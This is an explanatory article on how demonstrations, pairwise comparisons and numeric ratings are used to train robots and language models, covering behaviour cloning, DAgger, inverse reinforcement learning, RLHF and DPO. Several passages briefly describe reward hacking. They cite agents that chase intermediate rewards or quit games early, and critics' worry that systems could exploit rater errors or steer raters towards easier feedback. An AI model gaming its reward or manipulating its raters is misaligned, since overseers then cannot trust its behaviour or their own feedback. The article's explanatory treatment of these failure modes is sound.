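# Demonstrations, Pairwise Comparisons and Numeric Ratings as Human Feedback for Training AI

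## What are demonstrations, pairwise comparisons and numeric ratings?

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how an AI system should behave, which engineers use to train it. Three forms are common. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the system learns from the example. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. In a numeric rating, a person scores a single output on a fixed scale; a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating on a two-point scale. Engineers use these forms, alone or combined, to train robots, chatbots, translation programs and recommendation services.

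### Why ask people at all?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number that measures how well the system has just done. In an arcade game, the score can serve as the reward. For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to define one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, such as pixels and joint angles, and it is far from clear what formula would measure how clean the table is.

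Folding a towel raises the same difficulty. An engineer could reward a robot arm for shrinking the towel's outline on the table, but the arm could also do that by crumpling the towel into a ball. Writing a reward for a chatbot that answers medical questions is even harder, because no simple count of words or facts measures whether an answer is right, clear and safe for the person who asked.

A reward given only for final success is often too rare to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. A system can then collect the smaller rewards without ever succeeding. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what people wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that pursued intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others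 that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

Human feedback avoids the writing problem because people can often recognise a well-folded towel without being able to define one. Whether it also avoids reward hacking is disputed. Kaufmann and colleagues note that critics argue a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, or to steer its teachers towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

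### What the records contain

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action, such as a robot's next motor command or a chatbot's next word. A trajectory is a record of the situations the system met and the actions it took over a stretch of behaviour. For a chatbot, this is a prompt and the full response. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at each step, sometimes with later steps counting for less.

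*Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways to demonstrate a task to a robot. To demonstrate towel folding, for example, a person can move the robot's arm by hand, steer it remotely with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset, or fold the towel themselves while sensors record their movements. The third way is easiest for the demonstrator, but engineers must then translate the human movements into ones the robot can make.

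*XRoboToolkit* (2025), a system for steering robots remotely, provides an example of such a record. Its developers collected 100 demonstrations of a two-armed robot folding a small carpet. Each lasted about 20 seconds at 50 frames a second, or roughly 1,000 frames. Every frame holds 14 joint readings, the 14 position commands the operator sent at that moment, and colour images from three cameras. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, for an open-source robot learning library, describes much the same layout of state, action, camera image and timestamp.

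Demonstration datasets vary widely in size. For *MEVION* (2026), a low-cost two-armed robot, an operator recorded 15 demonstrations of folding a towel. The robot then completed the task more than five times in a row, even with the towel slightly out of place. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) used far more demonstrations, for household tasks including unfolding and folding garments.

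A comparison records much less. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, lasting one to two seconds each, and stored both clips and the person's preference. People could also call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each. If someone couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

Ratings are even simpler. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a mapping from a trajectory to a number. Its experiments used simulated feedback, with ratings given as whole numbers from 1 to 10.

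For the chatbot, suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist first. Answer B says yes, ibuprofen is safe for everyone. The table shows what one record might contain for each task, using invented scores and preferences.

| Feedback | Robot arm folding a towel | Chatbot answering the ibuprofen question |
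|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | About 1,000 frames, each with camera images, joint positions and the operator's command | The question, and a full answer written by a doctor |
| Pairwise comparison | Clip 1, clip 2, "clip 1 is better" | The question, answer A, answer B, "A is better" |
| Numeric rating | One clip, 7 out of 10 | The question, answer A, 8 out of 10 |

A person produces the behaviour in a demonstration, so they must be able to do the task and, in the robot's case, to do it through the robot. Comparisons and ratings convey less information, but they usually concern behaviour that the system produced, so the rater only has to judge it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a demonstration reveals the person's action at every time step, whereas a comparison reveals one choice between whole trajectories.

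Other kinds of feedback include stop signals, written comments and corrections. In *ClothDojo* (2026), a person corrected simulated garment-folding runs that had gone wrong by taking over and finishing the task in virtual reality.

### Two routes from feedback to behaviour

One way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to produce the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. *XRoboToolkit* applied this method to its 100 carpet demonstrations, starting from an existing large robot-control model. The resulting policy folded the carpet continuously for 30 minutes without a failure, taking about 30 seconds per fold, compared with 20 for the operators. Behaviour cloning needs no reward, but Ravichandar and colleagues observe that learning only from demonstrations limits a robot to its teacher's abilities.

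The other route is to use the feedback to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find an output. Engineers then train the policy by trial and error to score well on those predictions. This is what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy acted and learned to get higher predicted reward, while people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned to fit their answers. All three processes ran at the same time.

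Training a reward model saves a great deal of human time. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can score, but a reward model can score all of it once it has been trained on enough examples. Engineers can also test the reward model before any policy depends on it.

Demonstrations can take either route. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward that would explain them. Comparisons and ratings mostly go through a reward model, although methods that adjust a policy directly from comparisons have come back into use for language models.

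### Feedback as a noisy choice

Anyone who learns a reward from people has to allow for their mistakes. The standard assumption is that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In this noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(beta × value):

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

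The value of an option is its reward, and beta measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher reward. Suppose a neat, slow fold is worth 2 to a rater and a quick, loose one is worth 1. With beta at 1, the rater picks the neat fold with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With beta at 0, the rater picks each fold half the time, and with beta at 5, the rater picks the neat fold more than 99% of the time. The formula also covers more than two options. If a demonstrator with beta at 1 could produce the neat fold, the loose fold or a crumpled heap worth 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

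Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to infer what the rater values from the choice the rater makes. Suppose they think the rater is equally likely to care about neatness (values 2 and 1, as above) or speed (values 1 and 2), and the rater picks the neat fold. If the engineers assume a beta of 1, the probability that the rater cares about neatness rises from 50% to 73%. If they assume a beta of 5, it rises to over 99%. But suppose the rater actually cared about speed and clicked the wrong button. With a beta of 1, the engineers would still give speed a 27% probability. With a beta of 5, they would give it less than 1% and would need further evidence to correct the mistake.

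In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. In their simulations, setting beta too high did more damage than setting it too low, so they advise erring on the low side without a good estimate.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that the same formula can be applied to almost any kind of feedback. They treat the person giving feedback as choosing from a set of options, and the choice as evidence about the reward. Applying the formula requires specifying the options and the robot behaviour that each one stands for. This is trivial for a comparison, where the options are the two trajectories on the screen. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories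 the person could have shown. For an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing, which stand for the robot stopping where it is and the robot carrying on.

The options a person chose from determine what a learner can conclude from the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal and should avoid a rug. If the person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, the learner can infer something about the rug but not about the goal, because both paths end at the goal. If the person demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner can infer something about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

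That last inference, however, depends on a guess about which options the demonstrator had, because nobody observes them. If the learning algorithm assumes that every possible fold was available, when in fact the operator could barely control the gripper, it will wrongly infer that the operator preferred a clumsy fold.

Ratings fit this framework less neatly. Jeon and colleagues' catalogue includes a two-valued signal, reward or punishment, but no scale of 1 to 10. Studies of human trainers had found that people reward a robot for doing better than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a reward as a choice of what the robot did over what the trainer expected. Metz and colleagues instead train the reward model to reproduce the score, which assumes that a 7 means roughly the same thing each time someone gives it.

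The formula is an approximation even for comparisons. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better than the other, but people also misclick and lose concentration. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

### A short history

Learning from demonstration developed in robotics as an alternative to programming each movement by hand. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) sorted the field's many methods by how people gathered the examples and how the methods derived a policy from them. Ghosal and colleagues trace the idea of recovering the goal behind demonstrated behaviour to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. Ng and Russell brought the idea into AI in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning.

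A separate line of research trained programs on scores from people. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a trainer watched a program play and pressed one key for approval or another for disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or almost none. The best of the other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

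Two groups independently proposed reinforcement learning from comparisons in 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied it to large neural networks in 2017, using human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The name RLHF came a few years later, in work on language models.

### Noise, coverage, cost and gaming

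Choosing among demonstrations, comparisons and ratings means weighing four things, including noise and coverage. Noise is the gap between the feedback and what the person really wants. Its causes vary. A demonstrator may struggle to control a robot with many joints, while a rater may give the same answer a 6 in the morning and an 8 after lunch. Coverage is the range of situations and aspects of good behaviour that the feedback gives information about.

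Collecting feedback takes skill and equipment as well as time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per comparison. A carpet demonstration took 20 seconds and also required a robot, cameras and a trained operator, but it produced a thousand recorded actions, while a comparison produces one choice.

Gaming, or reward hacking, means earning a high measured reward through flaws in the human judgments or in the reward model that engineers built from them. How easily a system can do this depends on when people give feedback as well as what kind they give. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

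## How does a system learn from demonstrations?

Most systems that learn from demonstrations begin with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions. Its main weakness is that a policy which strays slightly from the demonstrations soon reaches situations that nobody demonstrated.

### Behaviour cloning for a robot

For the robot arm that folds towels, each recorded frame is one training example. The policy receives the frame's sensor readings and predicts a command. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the operator's command, and a training program adjusts the policy's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. The program repeats this over all the frames, usually many times.

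One common loss is the squared error:

loss = average over all recorded steps of (predicted command − operator's command)²

If the operator moved the gripper to 10 cm and the policy predicted 12 cm, the loss for that step is 4. A prediction of 11 cm would reduce the loss to 1.

Squared error works badly when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose half the operators pick up a towel by its left corner, at 0 cm, and half by its right corner, at 40 cm. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 20 cm, the middle of the edge, where no operator gripped the towel.

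Many newer robot policies therefore learn a range of likely actions and pick one. The general-purpose policy in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps, so it can reach for the left corner on one attempt and the right corner on the next. It also generates 50 commands at a time and carries out the first 15 or 25 before generating more, a technique called action chunking.

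These design choices matter a good deal. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) surveys policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It reports that a set of changes to one such policy, OpenVLA, raised its average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 76.5% to 97.1%. The changes included action chunking and a loss that uses absolute error.

### Supervised fine-tuning of language models

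For language models, engineers call behaviour cloning supervised fine-tuning. The situation is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The model gives every possible next word a probability. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that the demonstrator wrote:

loss = sum over the words of the answer of −log P(demonstrator's next word)

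Suppose the doctor's answer to the ibuprofen question begins "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". If the model gives "raise" a probability of 20% after "Ibuprofen can", that word adds 1.61 to the loss. If training lifts the probability to 80%, the word adds only 0.22.

The formula measures agreement with the doctor's wording, not medical accuracy. "Increase" would have been a harmless substitute for "raise", while "lower" would have been dangerous, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them because the doctor wrote neither.

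Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. After pre-training alone, a model may continue a question with more questions, as a web page might. Example answers teach it to reply, follow instructions and use the expected format. They also give reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, a sensible starting policy. People write some of these examples, but developers also use answers from stronger models or the best of a model's own answers.

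### Why small mistakes grow

Suppose a policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time and the task takes 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 0.99^100, or 37%. For a task of 1,000 steps, about the length of the carpet demonstrations in the previous section, the chance is roughly 0.004%.

The policy may not recover immediately from its mistakes, because skilled demonstrators seldom make those mistakes and so seldom show how to recover from them. The robotics company Physical Intelligence explains in its article *π∗0.6* (2025) that when the gripper lands in the wrong spot or knocks something over, the scene no longer resembles the training data, and the policy becomes more likely to make another, bigger mistake. According to the company, demonstrations alone can get a robot to succeed half the time without much difficulty, but getting it to succeed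 every time is very hard.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this compounding can lead a policy to make as many as T²ε mistakes, where T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visits. T is squared because there are T opportunities for a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

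With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 mistakes for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. A policy that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes. The bound is a worst case, but a policy that never recovers makes about half as many mistakes as the bound allows, because its first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through the task.

The problem can be even worse for robots. *Efficient Reductions* and much of the later work treat each action as either right or wrong, but a joint angle can be wrong by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. With discrete actions, such as words, errors grow at most polynomially.

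According to the same work, cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. In one experiment, a policy that refines random numbers into actions suffered less from compounding errors than squared-error cloning did. Action chunking helped further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends chunking, along with deliberately exploratory data. However, if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

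Physical Intelligence argues that compounding errors are less of a problem for language models, because these models produce a fixed output instead of acting on a changing world. This seems right for a single answer, although the model still has to continue from its own words, whereas in training it continued from the demonstrator's. The argument is less convincing for a language model that works as an agent, running commands and dealing with the results.

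### Asking for help where the learner goes wrong

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to imitate a person's steering in a kart-racing game. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of getting back from the edge.

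Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on everything, and return to step 2.

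In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

The researchers also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program in place of a human expert. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and never showed what to do right beside one. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the expert labelled those moments, and the policy learned to get free. The best version still covered only about 70% of the average stage.

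In theory, DAgger replaces the T²ε penalty with uTε, plus a constant, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with a loss of three steps, u is 3, and the penalty in the 100-step example falls from 10 to 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

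This formula also defines ε differently from the older bound, as the error rate that the best available policy achieves in the situations the learner visits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on this error being low. A network too simple to handle difficult situations won't benefit much from labels for them.

DAgger could succeed because it collects more labels as it goes or because those labels come from situations the learner has reached. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two effects. A policy trained on 26,373 labels from runs that the teacher controlled retrieved the object in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels from situations that the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the number of labels from the teacher's runs to 111,555 raised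 success only to 78.8%.

Step 3 is difficult for people, though. They struggle to choose the right commands for 14 robot joints from a recorded image. Sharing control during the run is also difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so the expert struggles to correct it.

In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble and hands back control once it is safe. In another, ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when several separately trained policies disagree, which suggests that the situation is new, or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task.

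### When plain cloning avoids the penalty

For years, the quadratic bound made cloning look fundamentally worse than DAgger on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the difference is smaller than it seemed if engineers train with the log loss used in supervised fine-tuning.

The older argument starts from the error rate at each step. In a task of T steps, the chance of making a mistake somewhere can be up to T times that rate, and the mistake can affect up to T steps, which gives the factor of T². Foster and colleagues start instead from the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's actions anywhere in the task. Until the first departure, the policy and the demonstrator are in the same situations. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether it is measured along the demonstrator's path or the policy's, so moving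 from one to the other does not compound the error.

For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that:

reward lost ≤ 8 × R × log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

R is the total reward at stake, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, the policy loses at most 14% of the total reward, however long the task is. If every step is worth one point, the limit is 14 points over 100 steps and 28 over 200, so it grows in proportion to T rather than T².

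This result holds only if the set of policies includes the demonstrator's own and the same network chooses the action at every step, as it does in nearly all modern systems. If a separate policy handles each step, N grows so fast with the length of the task that the quadratic penalty returns, and DAgger can help again.

The penalty can also return when the demonstrator is inconsistent, and in the worst case DAgger can't remove it. Inconsistency also slows learning, since halving the bound can take four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many from a consistent demonstrator.

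Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. As predicted, the cloned policies did not fall further behind the demonstrators on longer tasks. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

This result may offer little reassurance to anyone training a robot on human demonstrations. People are inconsistent, and a policy almost never reproduces a joint angle exactly, so the chance of some departure from the demonstrator is close to 100%. The result therefore doesn't contradict the exponential growth in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*. Foster and colleagues think interactive methods probably do have practical benefits that their assumptions are too coarse to capture.

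### Inferring the reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning, the alternative to cloning, searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations likely and then trains a policy to earn it.

The noisy-choice model supplies the probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a room in four steps, two of them on a rug, or go around the rug in six. Engineers assume that each step costs 1 and each step on the rug costs an extra amount, c, which they don't know. The route over the rug is then worth −4 − 2c, and the route around it −6. With beta at 1:

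P(around) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2 − 2c))

The formula gives a demonstrator a 12% chance of going around if c is 0 and an 88% chance if c is 2. Suppose a person demonstrates the task five times and goes around in four of them. The value of c that makes this most likely is about 1.7, where the formula gives an 80% chance of going around.

A real task has too many routes to list, so the algorithm guesses a value of c, works out how a robot with that reward would behave, and compares the result with the demonstrations. If the robot spends more time on the rug than the demonstrator did, the algorithm raises c, and if it spends less, the algorithm lowers c. When the reward is a weighted sum of quantities like time on the rug, the demonstrations are most likely under the weights that make the robot's average for each quantity match the demonstrator's.

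Learning a reward helps when conditions change. If someone moves the rug to the other side of the room, a cloned policy that learned to bear left may drive onto it. A robot that plans with the learned reward goes right, because each step on the rug still lowers its total reward by 1.7. But the engineers have to include the right quantities in the reward. If the demonstrator was really avoiding a slippery patch of floor under the rug, a robot using the learned reward will cross that patch once the rug is gone.

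Inverse reinforcement learning also takes more computation than cloning, because the algorithm must solve a planning problem for each guess at the reward, and it needs either a model of the environment or practice in it. Foster and colleagues cite earlier results in which methods that use such practice handled long tasks better than cloning, without further input from the expert.

### Robots that practise after imitating

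Training for the large robot policies of 2025 and 2026 generally starts with cloning teleoperated (remotely steered) demonstrations. Some developers then add corrections, practice or both. The technical paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence did this for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

In one study, a model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many robots and tasks, and was then fine-tuned on demonstrations of one target task. The robot then attempted that task repeatedly. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over when something went wrong. People also labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

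A second network learned from these labels to predict how many steps remained until success. Its predictions helped trace failures to their causes. For example, if the robot grips the handle of an espresso filter at a bad angle, the problem only shows later, when the filter won't fit into the machine. But the network's forecast can worsen as soon as the robot makes the bad grip.

The training program marked an action as positive if its outcome was sufficiently better than the network had predicted, and as negative if not. The researchers then retrained the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input, and set the mark to positive when they ran the robot. They marked every human correction as positive because they assumed that experts always correct well.

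For espresso and varied laundry, this stage more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. Three further experiments, each with two rounds of practice, show how much data the improvement took.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successful folds per hour, with over 90% success |
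| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | Twice as many boxes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

Two of the three used no corrections, so practice with success labels can be enough once cloning has produced a reasonable policy. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the robot's attempt, even experts do it unevenly, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

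Corrections can still speed up learning. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, reports that practice raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and that human interventions made learning a further 50% more efficient.

It also helps to trust some parts of a correction more than others. An operator who steers a gripper towards a hole may be precise about its sideways position but careless about its height. *BEE* (2026) estimates how consistent people's corrections are in each dimension of movement, and keeps the policy close to those corrections only in the dimensions where they are consistent. On three real tasks and one simulated task, its success rate averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice data.

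Cloning can also use data from another policy's practice, so that one policy copies skills the other acquired by trial and error. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on demonstrations, failed attempts, human interventions and the attempts π∗0.6 had made while practising. Without further training on single tasks, π0.7 roughly matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 and completed more laundry and boxes per hour.

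### What goes wrong with demonstrations

Some tasks are beyond any demonstrator, and even those that people do easily by hand can be hard to do through a robot.

Ai and colleagues asked ten of Physical Intelligence's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold a shirt using a pair of large robot arms. None of them had tried the task on those arms before, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The policy, which had not been trained on any laundry demonstrations from those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. Folding a shirt by hand is easy, so most of the operators' failures probably came from having to do it through unfamiliar machinery. If engineers had cloned those attempts without checking them, about one in five of the robot's training examples would have been a failure.

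Demonstrators also differ in speed, care and technique. To test how this affects training, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With ordinary cloning, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the policy worse.

The researchers then trained four more models with each demonstration labeled by its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. These models kept improving as the dataset grew. When running the robot, the researchers request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. The quality score is a numeric rating that makes poor demonstrations useful by identifying them as poor.

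A skilful and consistent demonstration can still be a poor guide to what someone wants. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers with four automated drivers: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that copied another student and one that copied their own driving. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own style was among the four, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

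On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. In each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% had misidentified their own.

The study is small, and its evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests, because the test counted each student's answers on the four tasks as separate data points. It also did not show that people dislike being driven the way they drive. Six of the 15 students never preferred a different style to their own, and in one task the preferred style was, on average, the more aggressive one. But the study exposes a problem that better equipment and more practice would not solve. A car that perfectly copied these students' driving would have driven many of them in a way they liked less than another available style, and they learned which style they preferred only by experiencing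 it as passengers.

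## How does a system learn from pairwise comparisons?

People who make pairwise comparisons judge behaviour rather than produce it. A training program turns many of their choices into a reward.

### From choices to rewards

The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the noisy-choice model with two options and beta set to 1:

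P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(reward of A) gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

In this form, the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose the careful answer to the ibuprofen question has a reward of 3 and the careless one a reward of 2. The gap is 1, so a rater prefers the careful answer with probability 73%. If the careful answer's reward were 4, the gap would be 2 and the probability 88%. Adding 5 to both rewards would then make them 9 and 7 but leave the probability at 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win.

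Setting beta to 1 loses nothing, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling beta.

Engineers don't know the rewards in advance. The reward model starts with arbitrary guesses, and training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

loss = sum over all comparisons of −log P(the output that the rater preferred)

| Gap in predicted reward | Predicted chance that the rater picks the higher output | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater doesn't |
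|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A confident prediction adds much more to the loss when it is wrong than it takes off when it is right. If raters choose the careful answer 88 times out of 100, the average loss is therefore lowest when the predicted gap is 2, and a larger gap would raise it.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows one way this randomness could arise. In its model, each rater is consistent but has a personal bias for or against each answer. A rater picks the worse answer when the difference in bias outweighs the gap in reward. If those differences follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If they follow the normal distribution instead, a reward gap of 1 means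 the rater has an 84% chance of picking the better answer, rather than 73%.

Sun and colleagues argue that the choice between such formulas is not crucial, because a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers. But the size of the gaps between scores also matters when engineers weigh reward against a penalty, as they usually do when training a policy.

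### Scoring outputs that nobody has compared

Bradley and Terry's method gives a score to each member of a fixed group, such as the teams in a league. Public chatbot rankings use it this way. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking that covers 130 language models and uses more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, by contrast, a response typically appears in only one comparison, and engineers also need scores for responses that nobody has written yet.

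The reward model therefore has to predict a score from the content of the response, just as a sports analyst might estimate a new team's strength from its players. For chatbots, engineers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number. If training on the comparisons leads this network to score ibuprofen answers higher when they warn about drug interactions, it may also score aspirin answers higher when they do.

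The standard RLHF pipeline for language models has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on demonstrations.
2. Generate two or more responses to each prompt, and ask raters to compare them.
3. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
4. Let the policy answer new prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Engineers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat steps 2 to 4.

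In step 4, the training program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that step 1 produced:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × log(policy's probability of the response ÷ starting model's probability of it)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Research papers often call it beta, but it is unrelated to the rater's reliability. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 1.15, which reduces a reward of 3 to 1.85.

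The penalty is there because raters mostly compared responses from the starting model or similar models, so the reward model is most accurate on those responses. A policy that drifts far from them may produce responses that score well but are bad, a form of reward hacking. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

### Training without a separate reward model

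Reinforcement learning makes this pipeline computationally demanding and often unstable, because engineers must run several large networks together and generate new responses throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

The derivation begins with the policy that would earn the highest average adjusted reward in step 4. Mathematicians already had a formula for it:

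best policy's probability = starting model's probability × exp(reward ÷ λ) ÷ Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible responses. But rearranging the formula gives:

reward = λ × log(best policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) + λ × log Z

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. It adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels out of the gap, just as adding 5 did. The gap therefore depends only on probabilities that engineers can calculate:

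gap = λ × (log of A's probability ratio − log of B's probability ratio)

DPO adjusts the policy directly, in effect using it as the reward model too. For each response in a pair, DPO divides the response's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model. It then compares the two ratios using the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the raters' choices more likely.

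Suppose λ is 0.5. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both ratios are 1, the gap is 0 and the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. If training doubles the probability of A and halves the probability of B, the gap becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.69. The predicted chance rises to 67%, and the loss on a comparison where the rater preferred A falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

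The adjustments are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones could make the model's output degenerate.

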